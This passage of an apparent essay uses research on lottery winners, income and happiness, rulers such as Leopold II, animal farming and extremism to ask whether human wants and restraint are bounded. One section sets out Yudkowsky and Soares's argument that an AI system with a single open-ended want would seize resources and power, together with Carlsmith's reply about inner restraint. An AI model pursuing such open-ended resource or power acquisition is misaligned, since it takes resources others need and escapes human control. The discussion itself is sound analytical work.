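Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) did a much better study of lottery wins. They surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish players between 5 and 22 years after the draw and compared people who had the same chance of winning. Large prizes raised overall life satisfaction for more than a decade, with no sign that the effect was fading. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. In a related paper, *Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits*, the same team estimated that satisfaction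 with personal finances rose by 0.067 standard deviations per $100,000, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. Oswald and Winkelmann, in *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction*, also found in German data that winners became more satisfied with their income.

Surveys of income also suggest that adaptation is incomplete. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' happiness stopped rising at about $75,000 a year, but Matthew Killingsworth later found no such plateau. The two sides worked together to explain the difference in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), which reanalysed reports that 33,391 working Americans had made on their phones several times a day. Above $100,000, happiness levelled off only among the least happy 15% to 20%, perhaps because money does little for grief or depression.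 For most people it kept rising, and each doubling of income was associated with roughly the same gain.

Median happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000, or about 1.2 points per doubling of income. If the pattern is causal and holds at higher incomes, going from $5 million to $10 million would add as much happiness as going from $50,000 to $100,000. Happiness would then keep rising with income without reaching a ceiling, but each extra dollar would soon add almost nothing.

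Killingsworth has since compared ordinary earners with the very rich. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires?*, people on low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4 out of 7, and the wealthiest groups close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. The comparison can't show that money caused the difference. There is also little evidence about the very richest. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues could find only one earlier sample, 49 Americans from the 1983 Forbes list.

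### Why standards rise with success

Even if more money makes people a little happier, they could still decide at some point that they have enough. They may not, partly because aspiration levels rise with success, as Simon expected. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*, for example, describes people's expectations and desires rising as they get used to higher incomes.

Luis Rayo and Gary Becker argued in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007) that natural selection should favour this kind of adjustment. They assumed that happiness has upper and lower limits and that people can't feel very small differences in it. For example, a forager's happiness might run from 0 to 100, with changes of less than one point too small for her to notice. Her daily harvest could be anything from 0 to 1,000 fruits. If her happiness has to cover that whole range, one point represents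 ten fruits, and a grove that yields 505 feels no better than one that yields 500. If it covers only harvests between 475 and 525, one point represents half a fruit, so the better grove feels ten points better and she chooses it.

Once she regularly brings home 525 fruits, every good day scores 100, so her feelings can't tell her which grove is best until the range moves up again. Selection would therefore favour a standard that rises and falls with her recent success and the success of other people in similar circumstances. On this argument, a limit on how happy someone can be doesn't restrict how much she tries to get.

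Rachit Dubey, Thomas Griffiths and Peter Dayan (2022) explored a similar idea in simulations. Some agents learned only from the reward for a task. For a second group, the reward also depended on how each result compared with their expectations and an aspiration level. The second group scored lower on the simulation's measure of happiness, but they learned faster and performed better in a wide range of environments, partly because the comparisons gave them a reason to explore. They performed poorly when nothing limited the comparisons, or when they had too many similar options.

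These results make Simon's satisficing less reassuring than it seemed. Someone who always stops at good enough, but raises her standard by 10% after each success, will have a standard 117 times as high after 50 successes. She satisfices at every step but could still end up, over a lifetime, where a maximizer would. Rayo and Becker's argument and the simulations show why rising standards can be useful, but not how fast or how far people's standards rise.

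### How much money would people want?

Economics textbooks often assume that people always want more. For *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022), Bain and Bongiorno asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and how much money they would have in it. People chose among imaginary lotteries whose prizes rose tenfold at each step, from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Bain explains in ZME Science's *How much money do you need for an ideal life?* that every lottery had the same odds, so that nobody would choose a smaller prize because it seemed easier to win.

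Depending on the country, between 8% and 39% chose the top prize. In 86% of the countries most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. Even $1 million is a modest sum for a whole life. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life?* notes that it is $25,000 a year over 40 years. People who chose the top prize tended to be younger and to care more about power and success. They were also more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although they didn't rank helping others any higher among their values. Some people may want unlimited money for unselfish reasons, such as eradicating a disease, which may take billions.

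The experiment removed the effort of getting rich, so tiredness can't explain why most people stopped at $10 million. But nobody received any money, so people gave up nothing by turning down an imaginary $100 billion, and some may have wanted to look modest. Rising aspirations are a more serious problem, because a person on an ordinary salary can't easily know what she would want after ten years with $10 million. *Do people believe that you can have too much money?* (Haesevoets, Dierckx and Van Hiel, 2022) also used imaginary jackpots. Across five studies, people generally expected their happiness to rise with the size of the prize up to a point and then fall. These were also predictions, and they don't fit well with Killingsworth's figures for the very rich.

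Data on people's real incomes provide a partial check. The economist Richard Easterlin used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 to argue that wants grow as fast as income. The surveys asked which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, people had and which they wanted. Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalysed the full data in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* and found that about a third of people had no unmet wants and that richer people had fewer. The list leaves out a great deal, as reviewers objected. Bain replies in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that Easterlin used the same list, and that only about half of the people surveyed said they wanted a lot of money. Both studies suggest that wanting money without limit is common but far from universal.

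### One want that never fills

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if most wants level off, this offers little protection. In their book, they claim that among an AI system's many complicated preferences, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", and that one open-ended preference is enough to make the whole set impossible to satisfy.

Even a weak want can take up nearly all of an agent's resources if it never levels off. Suppose an agent has ten wants. Each of the first nine adds one point of satisfaction per unit of resources until it is full at 10 units. The tenth adds only 0.001 points per unit but never fills. With 90 units, the agent spends nothing on the tenth want. With a million, it spends 999,910 units, or 99.99% of the total, on something it barely cares about. Its other nine wants are still fully satisfied, so it loses nothing by its own standards, but anyone else who needed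 those resources goes without.

Even a want with a set point can become open-ended if the agent keeps trying to make success more certain. Someone who wants only three glasses of water a day might, if powerful enough, seize the reservoir to be surer of getting them tomorrow. Yudkowsky and Soares cover this case when they write that an AI system could use more matter and energy to get what it wants more reliably.

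The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that an open-ended want gives an agent some reason to seek power, but not necessarily enough. An agent's decision also depends on how satisfied it is with its legitimate options, how much it dislikes the actions needed to gain power, and how much it fears failure. Suppose an official would gain 5 points from a bribe, dislikes corruption by 3 points, and would lose 40 points if caught. With a 10% chance of being caught, the bribe is worth 5 − 3 − 4 = −2 points, so she refuses it, even if she never stops wanting more money.

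If the chance of being caught falls to 1%, however, the bribe is worth 1.6 points and she accepts. An official who disliked corruption by 6 points would refuse even if she were certain not to be caught. Only this second official has enough inner restraint to refuse without outer limits. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume an AI system so dominant that it could take over very easily, and he doubts that this will be true of systems of intermediate ability. He also questions whether AI systems will have such a wide variety of wants.

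Carlsmith puts most weight on restraints that apply to actions instead of outcomes. A person who refuses to lie is not trying to minimize the number of lies in the world, and she may refuse to lie now even if this leads her to tell five lies later. She needs no extra money or power to follow her rule, whereas a goal of minimizing lies everywhere would be open-ended. But Carlsmith accepts that a capable system might find a harmful plan that involves no lying, which is called the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the restraint of AI systems smarter than people.

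### Status and wealth

Among human wants, status and wealth look the least bounded. In five studies with more than 6,000 people, Cameron Anderson, John Angus Hildreth and Daron Sharps (2020) found that people with high status wanted status more than people with low status did, even when the researchers assigned status at random. This was partly because people with high status felt more confident of getting or keeping it. This is the opposite of satiation, and it supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a mind with many wants will probably have at least one that is open-ended.

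But people don't always act on that want. Anderson and other colleagues (2012) found that nearly everyone wanted respect, but many preferred a middle or low rank in their group, especially when they thought they had little to contribute. In those cases, they believed others expected them to accept a lower place. This fits Carlsmith's reply, although a restraint that depends on other people's expectations may weaken in someone who no longer has to care what others think.

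The psychologist Michael Norton worked with Donnelly on the study of millionaires. He told *The Atlantic* in 2018 that when asked how much money they would need to be perfectly happy, nearly all of the millionaires, however rich, said two or three times as much as they had. Someone who started with $1 million and tripled her target each time she reached it would be aiming for more than $2 billion after seven rounds. Bain and Bongiorno's respondents, most of whom thought $10 million or less would be plenty, may therefore have underestimated how much their own wants would grow.

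A field experiment measured how often people resist such a want when the risk is low. Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) handed more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets to staff at banks, hotels and other places in 40 countries. The staff contacted the owner 40% of the time when the wallet held no money and 51% of the time when it held about $13. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets with about $94, and the rate was 72%. Their explanation was that people cared about the owner and did not want to see themselves as thieves, a feeling that grows with the amount. But $94 is a small temptation, and more than a quarter of the staff who received those wallets did not contact the owner.

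## What do people do with sudden wealth or great power?

Most people never face a temptation much larger than a lost wallet. Lottery winners are the cleanest test of what people do when they can suddenly afford much more of what they want, because winners are chosen at random. Rulers face far larger temptations, but they are rarely chosen that way.

### Lottery winners

Most lottery winners keep working, but slightly less. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players, again comparing people for whom only luck decided the size of the prize. A win of a million kronor (about $140,000) lowered yearly earnings by about 5.5%, and the effect lasted more than ten years. Winners worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and about 2% left the workforce. Winners were no more likely than others to change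 employer or occupation.

Americans respond more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) matched state lottery prizes to tax records and found that households earned about $2.30 less a year for every extra $100 of wealth. At that rate, a household with an extra $1 million would earn about $23,000 less a year. Households that were poor before the win used most of the money to buy more, while the richest quarter used a larger share of it to work less.

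Lottery winners in Sweden and Norway saved most of the money. Most Swedish winners still had a significant part of it ten years after the draw, according to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*. In Norway, *MPC Heterogeneity and Household Balance Sheets* found that winners' spending peaked in the year of the win and returned to normal within five years. But winners of about $1,500 who had little in the bank spent all of it within the year.

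These findings conflict with the popular story of the lottery winner who ends up ruined. Some winners do get into trouble, but often they were already under extreme financial stress, as the Roosevelt Institute's *Understanding the Effects of Windfalls* (2023) points out. Scott Hankins, Mark Hoekstra and Paige Skiba (2011) studied financially stressed winners in Florida. Those who won $50,000 to $150,000 went bankrupt less often than small winners for the first two years but more often for the next three, so the money postponed bankruptcy rather than preventing it.

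Winners also share some of the money. In an older survey of British winners, reported by The Independent, 83% had given some to their families. Geys and Sørensen (2025), in *Transitory Income Windfalls and Charitable Giving*, found that Norwegians who won more than $10,000 became more likely to give to charity and gave a larger share of their income for years afterwards. But when Kotsadam and Somville (2024), in *Wealth and charitable giving*, offered winners and losers of an Ethiopian housing lottery the chance to donate, the winners were no more likely to give than the losers, even though winning a home had made them much richer.

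Sudden wealth shifts people's politics slightly towards their own financial interests. *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) used the same survey of Swedish lottery players that had shown lasting gains in life satisfaction. For each $100,000 won, opposition to taxes on capital rose by 0.044 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. Sweden's former wealth tax would have cost a $100,000 winner up to $803 a year. But winners did not become detectably more hostile to redistribution or more tolerant of immoral behaviour, and they were no more likely to vote or run for office.

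People who receive money by chance spread it over leisure, security, family and sometimes charity, as the moderate reading of human values predicts. But the prizes were modest, with only about 1,500 in the Swedish study of work exceeding a million kronor, and even the biggest winners still had to obey the law and get along with their neighbours. Lottery wins make people more comfortable but give them little power over others, so they are weak evidence of what people do with such power.

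### Does power change people or release them?

In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed that powerful people attend to rewards and act on their impulses because they have more resources and meet less interference, while people without power watch for threats and hold back. They called this the approach-inhibition theory of power. Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, pooled 813 samples with nearly 270,000 participants and found good support for the theory. Power increased the pursuit of rewards more than it reduced caution, and most of its effect on behaviour came through emotion.

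In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Tyler Sabey compares power to caffeine, saying that power strengthens whatever would normally be there. Powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also more likely to take rash risks, act aggressively and commit sexual harassment.

If that is right, the effect of power should depend on a person's existing values. DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, tested this with a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. They measured moral identity, which is how much being a moral person matters to someone's self-image. Among people with a weak moral identity, those who felt powerful acted more selfishly than those who didn't, but among people with a strong one they acted less selfishly, apparently because they noticed the moral side of a decision more.

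In a less encouraging experiment, reported in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues made some people leaders and let them decide how much money they and their followers would get. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing an option that shrank the group's total. Among 478 participants, leaders did this more when they had more followers and when they had more discretion. In a second experiment, the researchers measured personality first and followed leaders over time. People who scored high on honesty behaved better at the start, but PsyPost reports that their honesty did not protect them from corruption as the game went on.

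The effect of discretion could come from selfishness that leaders already had, since discretion gives them more ways to pay themselves. The effect of having more followers is harder to explain this way, because *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) found that leaders with more followers also reasoned about moral problems in a less principled way. Power may both let people act on existing selfishness and change how they think. The second is more worrying, because a person's record before she gained power would then be a poor guide to what she does with it.

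Some famous results in this field have not held up. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to recall a time when they had power and then draw a letter E on their own foreheads. They more often drew it to read correctly to themselves and backwards to everyone else, as if power had made them forget other points of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* reports that a large replication project found no such effect. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tested the effect again in three samples and found an overall odds ratio of 0.85, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 1.33. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect.

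Asking people to remember a time when they had power may not make them feel powerful. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* found that the usual methods of making people feel powerful failed in two of three studies. Paul Piff and colleagues reported in 2012 that drivers of expensive cars cut off other drivers and pedestrians more often. But *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* repeated both observations with careful methods and found no link between status and bad conduct.

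Experiments that give people real control over money are better evidence than those that rely on memories. But the leaders in these experiments controlled small sums for a short time and knew that researchers would see every choice.

### How much does one ruler matter?

Rulers control armies and treasuries for years, but it is hard to tell how much of what happens under them is their doing. Countries often replace their leaders because of a war or an economic crisis, so any change under a new leader may have other causes. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the state of the economy. If leaders made no difference, growth should change no more around these deaths than at any other time.

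Growth did change more. Jones and Olken estimated that replacing a leader with one a standard deviation better raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, enough to make a country about a third richer after 20 years. They found a large effect in autocracies but could not detect one in democracies.

Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer (2020) found the same contrast among European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century. These monarchs inherited their thrones, and generations of marriage between cousins made some much less able than others, for reasons unrelated to their countries' needs. Able monarchs strengthened their states, except where a parliament tightly limited the crown.

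A ruler's own qualities therefore matter most where external limits are weakest, so unchecked rulers are the most useful cases for judging human values. Mass killing is the clearest extreme to look for. The Early Warning Project, a research programme at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, defines it as an armed group, usually a state, deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group within a year. A new episode begins in slightly more than 1% of countries each year. If a typical leader stays in power for five years, the chance that one begins during their rule is about 5%.

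Rates vary widely around that average, since stable democracies almost never do this to their own citizens. Barbara Harff (2003) studied 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997, when rulers had motive and opportunity. Genocide or political mass murder occurred in 35 of them, or 28%.

Most rulers do not carry out mass killings, even in a crisis, but a few do enormous harm. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, and attributed about 128 million of these deaths to four regimes: the Soviet Union, communist China, Nazi Germany and Nationalist China. Other scholars consider several of his figures too high, but few doubt that a handful of regimes account for most of the deaths. Anyone deciding whether to trust an unknown mind with great power should consider both that most rulers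 were probably fairly moderate and that the worst ones did most of the killing.

The 5% figure also excludes rulers who do serious harm short of mass killing, such as one who steals half the budget and jails her critics.

### One king, two countries

Leopold II, who became king in 1865, was a fairly ordinary constitutional monarch in Belgium. Under the constitution, his acts had no force unless a minister also signed them, and parliament controlled the money. He asked for compulsory military service for decades and got it only in 1909, a few days before he died. He also signed laws that restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote.

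In 1885 the great powers recognized Leopold II, the king of Belgium, as sovereign of the Congo Free State, a territory more than 70 times the size of Belgium. It had no parliament, and Leopold never visited it. In the early 1890s, as demand for rubber rose, his government claimed nearly all the land and whatever grew on it. Soldiers held women hostage until the men of their village delivered their quota of wild rubber. Officers who suspected their men of wasting ammunition demanded a severed hand for each cartridge, and some soldiers cut hands off living people to make up the number.

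The Congo's population fell through murder, hunger, disease and a collapse in births. Estimates of the fall run from about one million to more than ten million, because nobody took a census at the time. Leopold spent some of the profits on a triumphal arch in Brussels. An international campaign forced him to hand the Congo over to Belgium in 1908.

Leopold ruled both Belgium and the Congo, so his character can't explain the difference between them. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (2007) argued that the difference comes from how many people a ruler has to please. Leopold needed the support of ministers and voters in Belgium, but in the Congo he needed only officials and soldiers, whom he could pay with the money from rubber.

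Racism is an obvious alternative explanation. Leopold, like most Europeans of his time, cared far less about Africans than about Belgians, and he never saw his orders carried out. Bueno de Mesquita replies that Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same territory from 1965 to 1997 with few limits on his power, also plundered it, even though he was Congolese. This is a good reply about the plunder, but Mobutu's rule caused far fewer deaths, so indifference to the victims probably explains part of the scale of the killing under Leopold.

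Leopold II of Belgium wanted money, prestige and fine buildings, as many rich men do, but the way he pursued these ordinary goals had extreme results for the Congolese. His administration rewarded officials for the amount of rubber they brought in and put almost no value on the lives of the people who collected it.

### Who ends up with power?

Rulers are not a random sample of people, which is one reason to be careful with their record. Most of them wanted power badly enough to fight for it. Money alone doesn't seem to create this ambition. In the Swedish lottery study, Brännlund and colleagues found that winning $100,000 barely changed the chance of standing for office.

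Whether power attracts worse people depends partly on what they expect to do with it. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) asked Indian students to roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher scores. Students whose totals were suspiciously high were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test in Denmark, where corruption is rare and officials earn less than they could elsewhere, and found that more honest students were more likely to want public jobs.

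Selection also happens once someone is in office. In a dictatorship, a gentle ruler may lose power to a ruthless rival, which would make the rulers who survive look worse than people in general. Colleagues may also remove a reckless ruler before she can do her worst, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect. Atrocities by autocrats are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary people than they seem. The moderation of elected leaders is also weaker evidence than it seems, because parties and voters chose them partly for looking safe.

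### What holds the powerful back?

Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal in power, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by secret plotting or with the help of others. Dictators are vulnerable in this way too. Milan Svolik (2012) studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them (68%) in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32.

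Rulers also depend on helpers, who have values of their own. Suppose an atrocity requires 50 officials, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If fear lowers each official's chance of refusing to 1%, the chance that nobody refuses rises to about 61%. Real officials watch one another, and a ruler can often replace those who refuse, so the need for helpers usually protects against atrocities less than this calculation suggests. But part of what looks like a ruler's moderation may be due to the values of the people who would have to carry out her orders.

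Death also limits rulers, since none has had centuries to pursue a plan. Jones and Olken could do their study only because every autocrat dies and a successor with different views usually follows.

There is also some evidence of inner restraint. George Washington gave up command of his victorious army in 1783, when the American Congress was too weak to make him do so, and left the presidency in 1797 although no law limited his terms. Nelson Mandela stepped down in 1999 after one term, though he could easily have had a second. Both men were greatly admired for these choices, and that admiration was itself a reward.

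Most powerful people do not pursue extreme outcomes, but outer limits explain much of this. The contrast between autocracies and democracies, and between Leopold's two countries, would be hard to explain if inner restraint were the main reason. But if outer limits were the only reason, most rulers in Harff's 126 crises should have turned to mass murder, and 72% of the crises passed without it. Some of those rulers had other reasons to hold back, such as a foreign patron or a weak army, so that figure overstates their restraint by an unknown amount. The behaviour of rulers alone cannot settle what such moderation proves about learned values.

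### Those who cannot fight back

David Hume extended the point about equality in 1751 by imagining rational creatures who lived among people but were too weak to resist them or make their resentment felt. He thought people would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently, but no duties of justice towards them. He added that people are plainly in this position towards animals.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counts more than 80 billion land animals slaughtered for food each year, about ten for every person alive. Roughly nine in ten are chickens. Alison Mood and colleagues (2023) estimated that fish farms killed another 78 to 171 billion fish in 2019. Most farmed land animals live in intensive systems that give them little space and often prevent much of their natural behavior.

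Few people want animals to suffer, but people do want cheap meat and eggs, so breeders search for the most profitable birds. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a 1957 strain of chicken and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older strain weighed 0.9 kg and the newer one 4.2 kg. Fast-growing birds often have trouble walking. As in the Congo, an ordinary want, a thorough search for ways to satisfy it, and victims who have no say combine to produce an extreme outcome for the victims.

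Concern for animals has grown, although animals have gained no power to demand it. The European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012. In 2018, about 63% of California voters voted to ban the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small enclosures. About 40% of American laying hens were cage-free in 2024, up from well under 10% in 2010. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who thought animals should have the same rights as people rose from 25% in 2008 to 32% in 2015.

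People's diets have changed much less. In Gallup's 2023 survey, 4% of Americans called themselves vegetarian and 1% vegan, and world meat production is about five times what it was in 1961. People's concern for animals is real, but it usually gives way when acting on it would require a large sacrifice. Many seem willing to vote for somewhat more expensive eggs but not to give up chicken.

Helplessness doesn't always lead to bad treatment. People spend a great deal on dogs and cats, and most parents treat their babies well although a baby can't retaliate. Natural selection gave parents strong feelings for their children, and pets live close enough to their owners for the owners to become attached. Affection for particular individuals protects the weak in these cases, but it extends much less reliably to strangers, such as broiler chickens or, in Leopold's case, the Congolese.

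### What would separate restraint from constraint?

In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd called Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible, and he uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. The speaker who tells the story argues that anyone would behave like this if nobody could catch them. A real test would give this kind of power to randomly chosen ordinary people and let them keep it for many years. They would have to know that nobody could punish them or refuse to help them, and outsiders would have to be able to find out what they did. Every existing record of people who gained sudden wealth or power lacks at least one of these conditions.

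| Record | How people got power | Scale of power | Outer limits that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | Chance | Some extra money | Nearly all |
| Leaders in experiments | The researchers' choice | Small payments, briefly | Researchers see every decision |
| Hereditary monarchs | Birth | A country | Nobles, rivals and death |
| Modern autocrats | Ambition and luck | A country | Plotters, helpers and death |
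| People who eat farmed animals | Being human | Nearly complete | Cost and some laws |

Among powerful people, hereditary monarchs may be the best cases for judging inner restraint, since they did not have to fight for their thrones. But courtiers raised them to expect obedience, so they differ from an adult who grew up under ordinary limits and then lost them. People who lost their limits late in life, as Leopold did in the Congo, are very rare, and they can often destroy evidence of what they did. In August 1908, shortly before Belgium took over the Congo, Leopold's staff in Brussels burned most of the Congo state's archives, which took eight days according to the historian Adam Hochschild.

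## Why do some people pursue one value at any cost?

A zealot resembles the single-minded agent in arguments about AI more closely than most people do. He approves of the one thing he wants, may plan for decades to get it, and will give up almost everything else for it. Addicts, by contrast, often wish they wanted the drug less, and Leopold wanted only what many rich men want. Zeal is also a learned value, since nobody is born devoted to a caliphate or a classless society.

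### When one need crowds out the rest

In *On the psychology of extremism*, the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues explain extremism as an imbalance between needs. In a moderate person, each need limits what the person will do for the others. A man who wants admiration also wants to stay alive and see his children, so he rules out ways of winning admiration that would get him killed. In an extremist, one need has become so dominant that it pushes the others aside, and they no longer limit what the person will do to satisfy it.

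Suppose the man scores two plans. Coaching a youth football team earns 5 points for admiration, 2 for family and 0 for safety. Joining a distant war earns 9 for admiration, −6 for family and −8 for safety. If all three needs count fully, coaching scores 7 and the war scores −5. If family and safety count for only a tenth as much, the war scores 7.6 and coaching scores 5.2. He now prefers the war because he gives little weight to the harm to his family and safety, though he wants admiration no more than before. The enchanted broom's program similarly gave no weight to a wet floor.

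Thirst can override an animal's other needs until the animal drinks. Kruglanski (2018), in *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession*, argues that such imbalances between needs are usually brief in other species but can last in people. He thinks the dominant need in violent extremists is to matter and be respected, and that it stays dominant when a story presents violence as the way to matter and trusted friends or relatives believe the story too.

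Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Kruglanski (2017) tested part of this on records of 1,496 people in the United States who had committed ideologically motivated crimes. Those who had failed at work or in relationships were more likely to have used violence, as were those with radical friends. But the study compared violent extremists only with non-violent ones. Millions of people lose jobs and partners without becoming extremists, so the theory describes an extremist's state of mind better than it predicts who will become one.

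The same imbalance can also do good. *The Call of the Wild* (Kruglanski, Szumowska and Kopetz, 2021) proposes one mechanism for all extremism, helpful or harmful. According to *Living on the Edge* (Moskalenko and Kruglanski, 2025), whether extremism ends in greatness or catastrophe depends mostly on the path it takes. A doctor who gives up her family life and her health to fight epidemics is extreme in this sense, but her patients are better off.

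Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues, in *To the Fringe and Back*, argue that extremism is rare because few people can sustain the imbalance. But they also define extremism as a departure from general norms, which makes it rare by definition. If a whole country took up a cause with the same intensity, that would no longer count as extremism. Their claim that the imbalance is hard to sustain is more useful, because it predicts that many extremists will eventually give up.

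### Values that people refuse to sell

Researchers call a value sacred if people refuse to trade it for money or other material benefits. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for a child's liver transplant and spending the money on other hospital needs. People thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the child, because merely considering the trade offended them. But Tetlock found that people often accept such trades when someone presents them differently, and he suspected that many sacred values are only "pseudosacred".

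In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) ran surveys and experiments with 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises on offer, and some said they would refuse however great the benefit to their people. These "moral absolutists" made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

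Each person responded to one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment, the basic version asked settlers to accept Israel giving up 99% of the West Bank. In the second version, the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. The third version included no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to many of them.

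Offering money made non-absolutists less hostile to the deal, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The symbolic concession reduced absolutists' anger and support for violence. Among settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence to a quarter of those under the basic deal. If 20% would have given intense support under the basic deal, about 6% would have with the concession. The absolutists did not think the concession made peace more likely to succeed, so they seem to have cared about the gesture itself.

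The deals were hypothetical, and in some of the experiments people predicted how much violence their own side would support instead of saying what they would do. But the reaction does not seem limited to this conflict. In a text published by Library of Social Science (2018), Scott Atran reports that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

Refusing to sell something is different from wanting as much of it as possible. A settler who would turn down any sum for the land he lives on may not want to conquer more. The same refusal to trade also restrains people. Most would not kill a child for money, and a higher offer would only disgust them more. Sacred values become dangerous when defending one seems to require harming others and the person has no equally sacred value that forbids it.

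### Fighters who put a cause before their families

Atran and the psychologist Ángel Gómez call people "devoted actors" if they hold a value sacred and feel fused with a group that shares it. To measure fusion, they ask people to choose from pictures of a small circle for the self and a larger one for the group, with different amounts of overlap. People who choose complete overlap count as fused.

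*The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez, Atran and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 56 men fighting the Islamic State (ISIS) on the front line in northern Iraq in early 2016. They were Kurdish Peshmerga, Kurds in the Iraqi army and Sunni Arab militiamen. The researchers asked which of five things each man would do for his sacred values, such as Kurdish independence or the unity of Iraq: die, let his family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children. On average, Peshmerga said they would do 2.6 of the five, army Kurds 1.8 and militiamen 1.7.

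They then made the men choose between their most important values and their most important groups. Fifty-nine percent chose a value over their own family at least once, and these men were willing to make more of the sacrifices. In a parallel online study of 545 people in Spain, more than 77% chose the family. Those who chose the value also said they would sacrifice more for it.

More than 90% of the fighters were also fused with their families, and fighters became very emotional when they discussed choosing between family and the cause. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a dominant need suppresses the others, because these men still cared deeply about their families even though they put the cause first. Some extremists may stop feeling their other needs, while others may still feel them and painfully override them. The difference matters for whether they can change, because a man who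 still cares about what he is giving up has a reason to reconsider.

Everyone in the frontline sample was already at war, so the study can't show that devotion made them fight. Those who had been wounded, just over half, said they were willing to sacrifice more. Gómez and Atran take this as a sign that the men meant what they said, but being wounded could also have deepened their commitment. The team also interviewed captured ISIS fighters, but too few for statistical analysis. Many moderate people would endorse defending one's home against ISIS, so the frontline sample is better evidence about self-sacrifice than about fanaticism.

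### From an ideal to a famine

China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, is one of the best-documented cases of a cause becoming government policy, a process that surveys of individuals can't show. Mao Zedong wanted a communist society of plenty and said that China would overtake Britain in steel within 15 years. To reach these goals, the Communist Party merged almost all rural households into about 26,000 communes, replaced family kitchens with free canteens, and sent tens of millions of peasants to smelt iron in small furnaces, often while crops stood unharvested in the fields.

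Mao set the direction, and officials at every level looked for ways to follow it. They competed to announce record harvests from deep ploughing and very dense planting. The government claimed a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the real figure was about 200 million. Because the state took its share according to what officials reported, exaggeration took food from the people who grew it. If a county harvests 100 tonnes, reports 200, and owes the state 30% of what it reports, it hands over 60 tonnes and keeps 40. With an honest report, it would have kept 70. In 1959 the national harvest fell to 170 million tonnes, but the state collected about 40% of it, up from about a quarter in 1957. It also exported about 4 million tonnes that year.

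Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) calculated that China still produced enough food in 1959 to avoid mass starvation. They also found that more people died that year in regions that grew more food per person, the reverse of what a simple crop failure would cause. The state had taken too much from the places it believed were richest.

Many of the officials responsible were not zealots. James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011) found that provincial leaders ranked just below full members of the party's Central Committee took more grain than full members did. The lower-ranking leaders had more to gain from pleasing Mao. A few people devoted to an ideal thus set a measure that thousands of ambitious people tried to raise, and nobody gained by reporting the harm this did.

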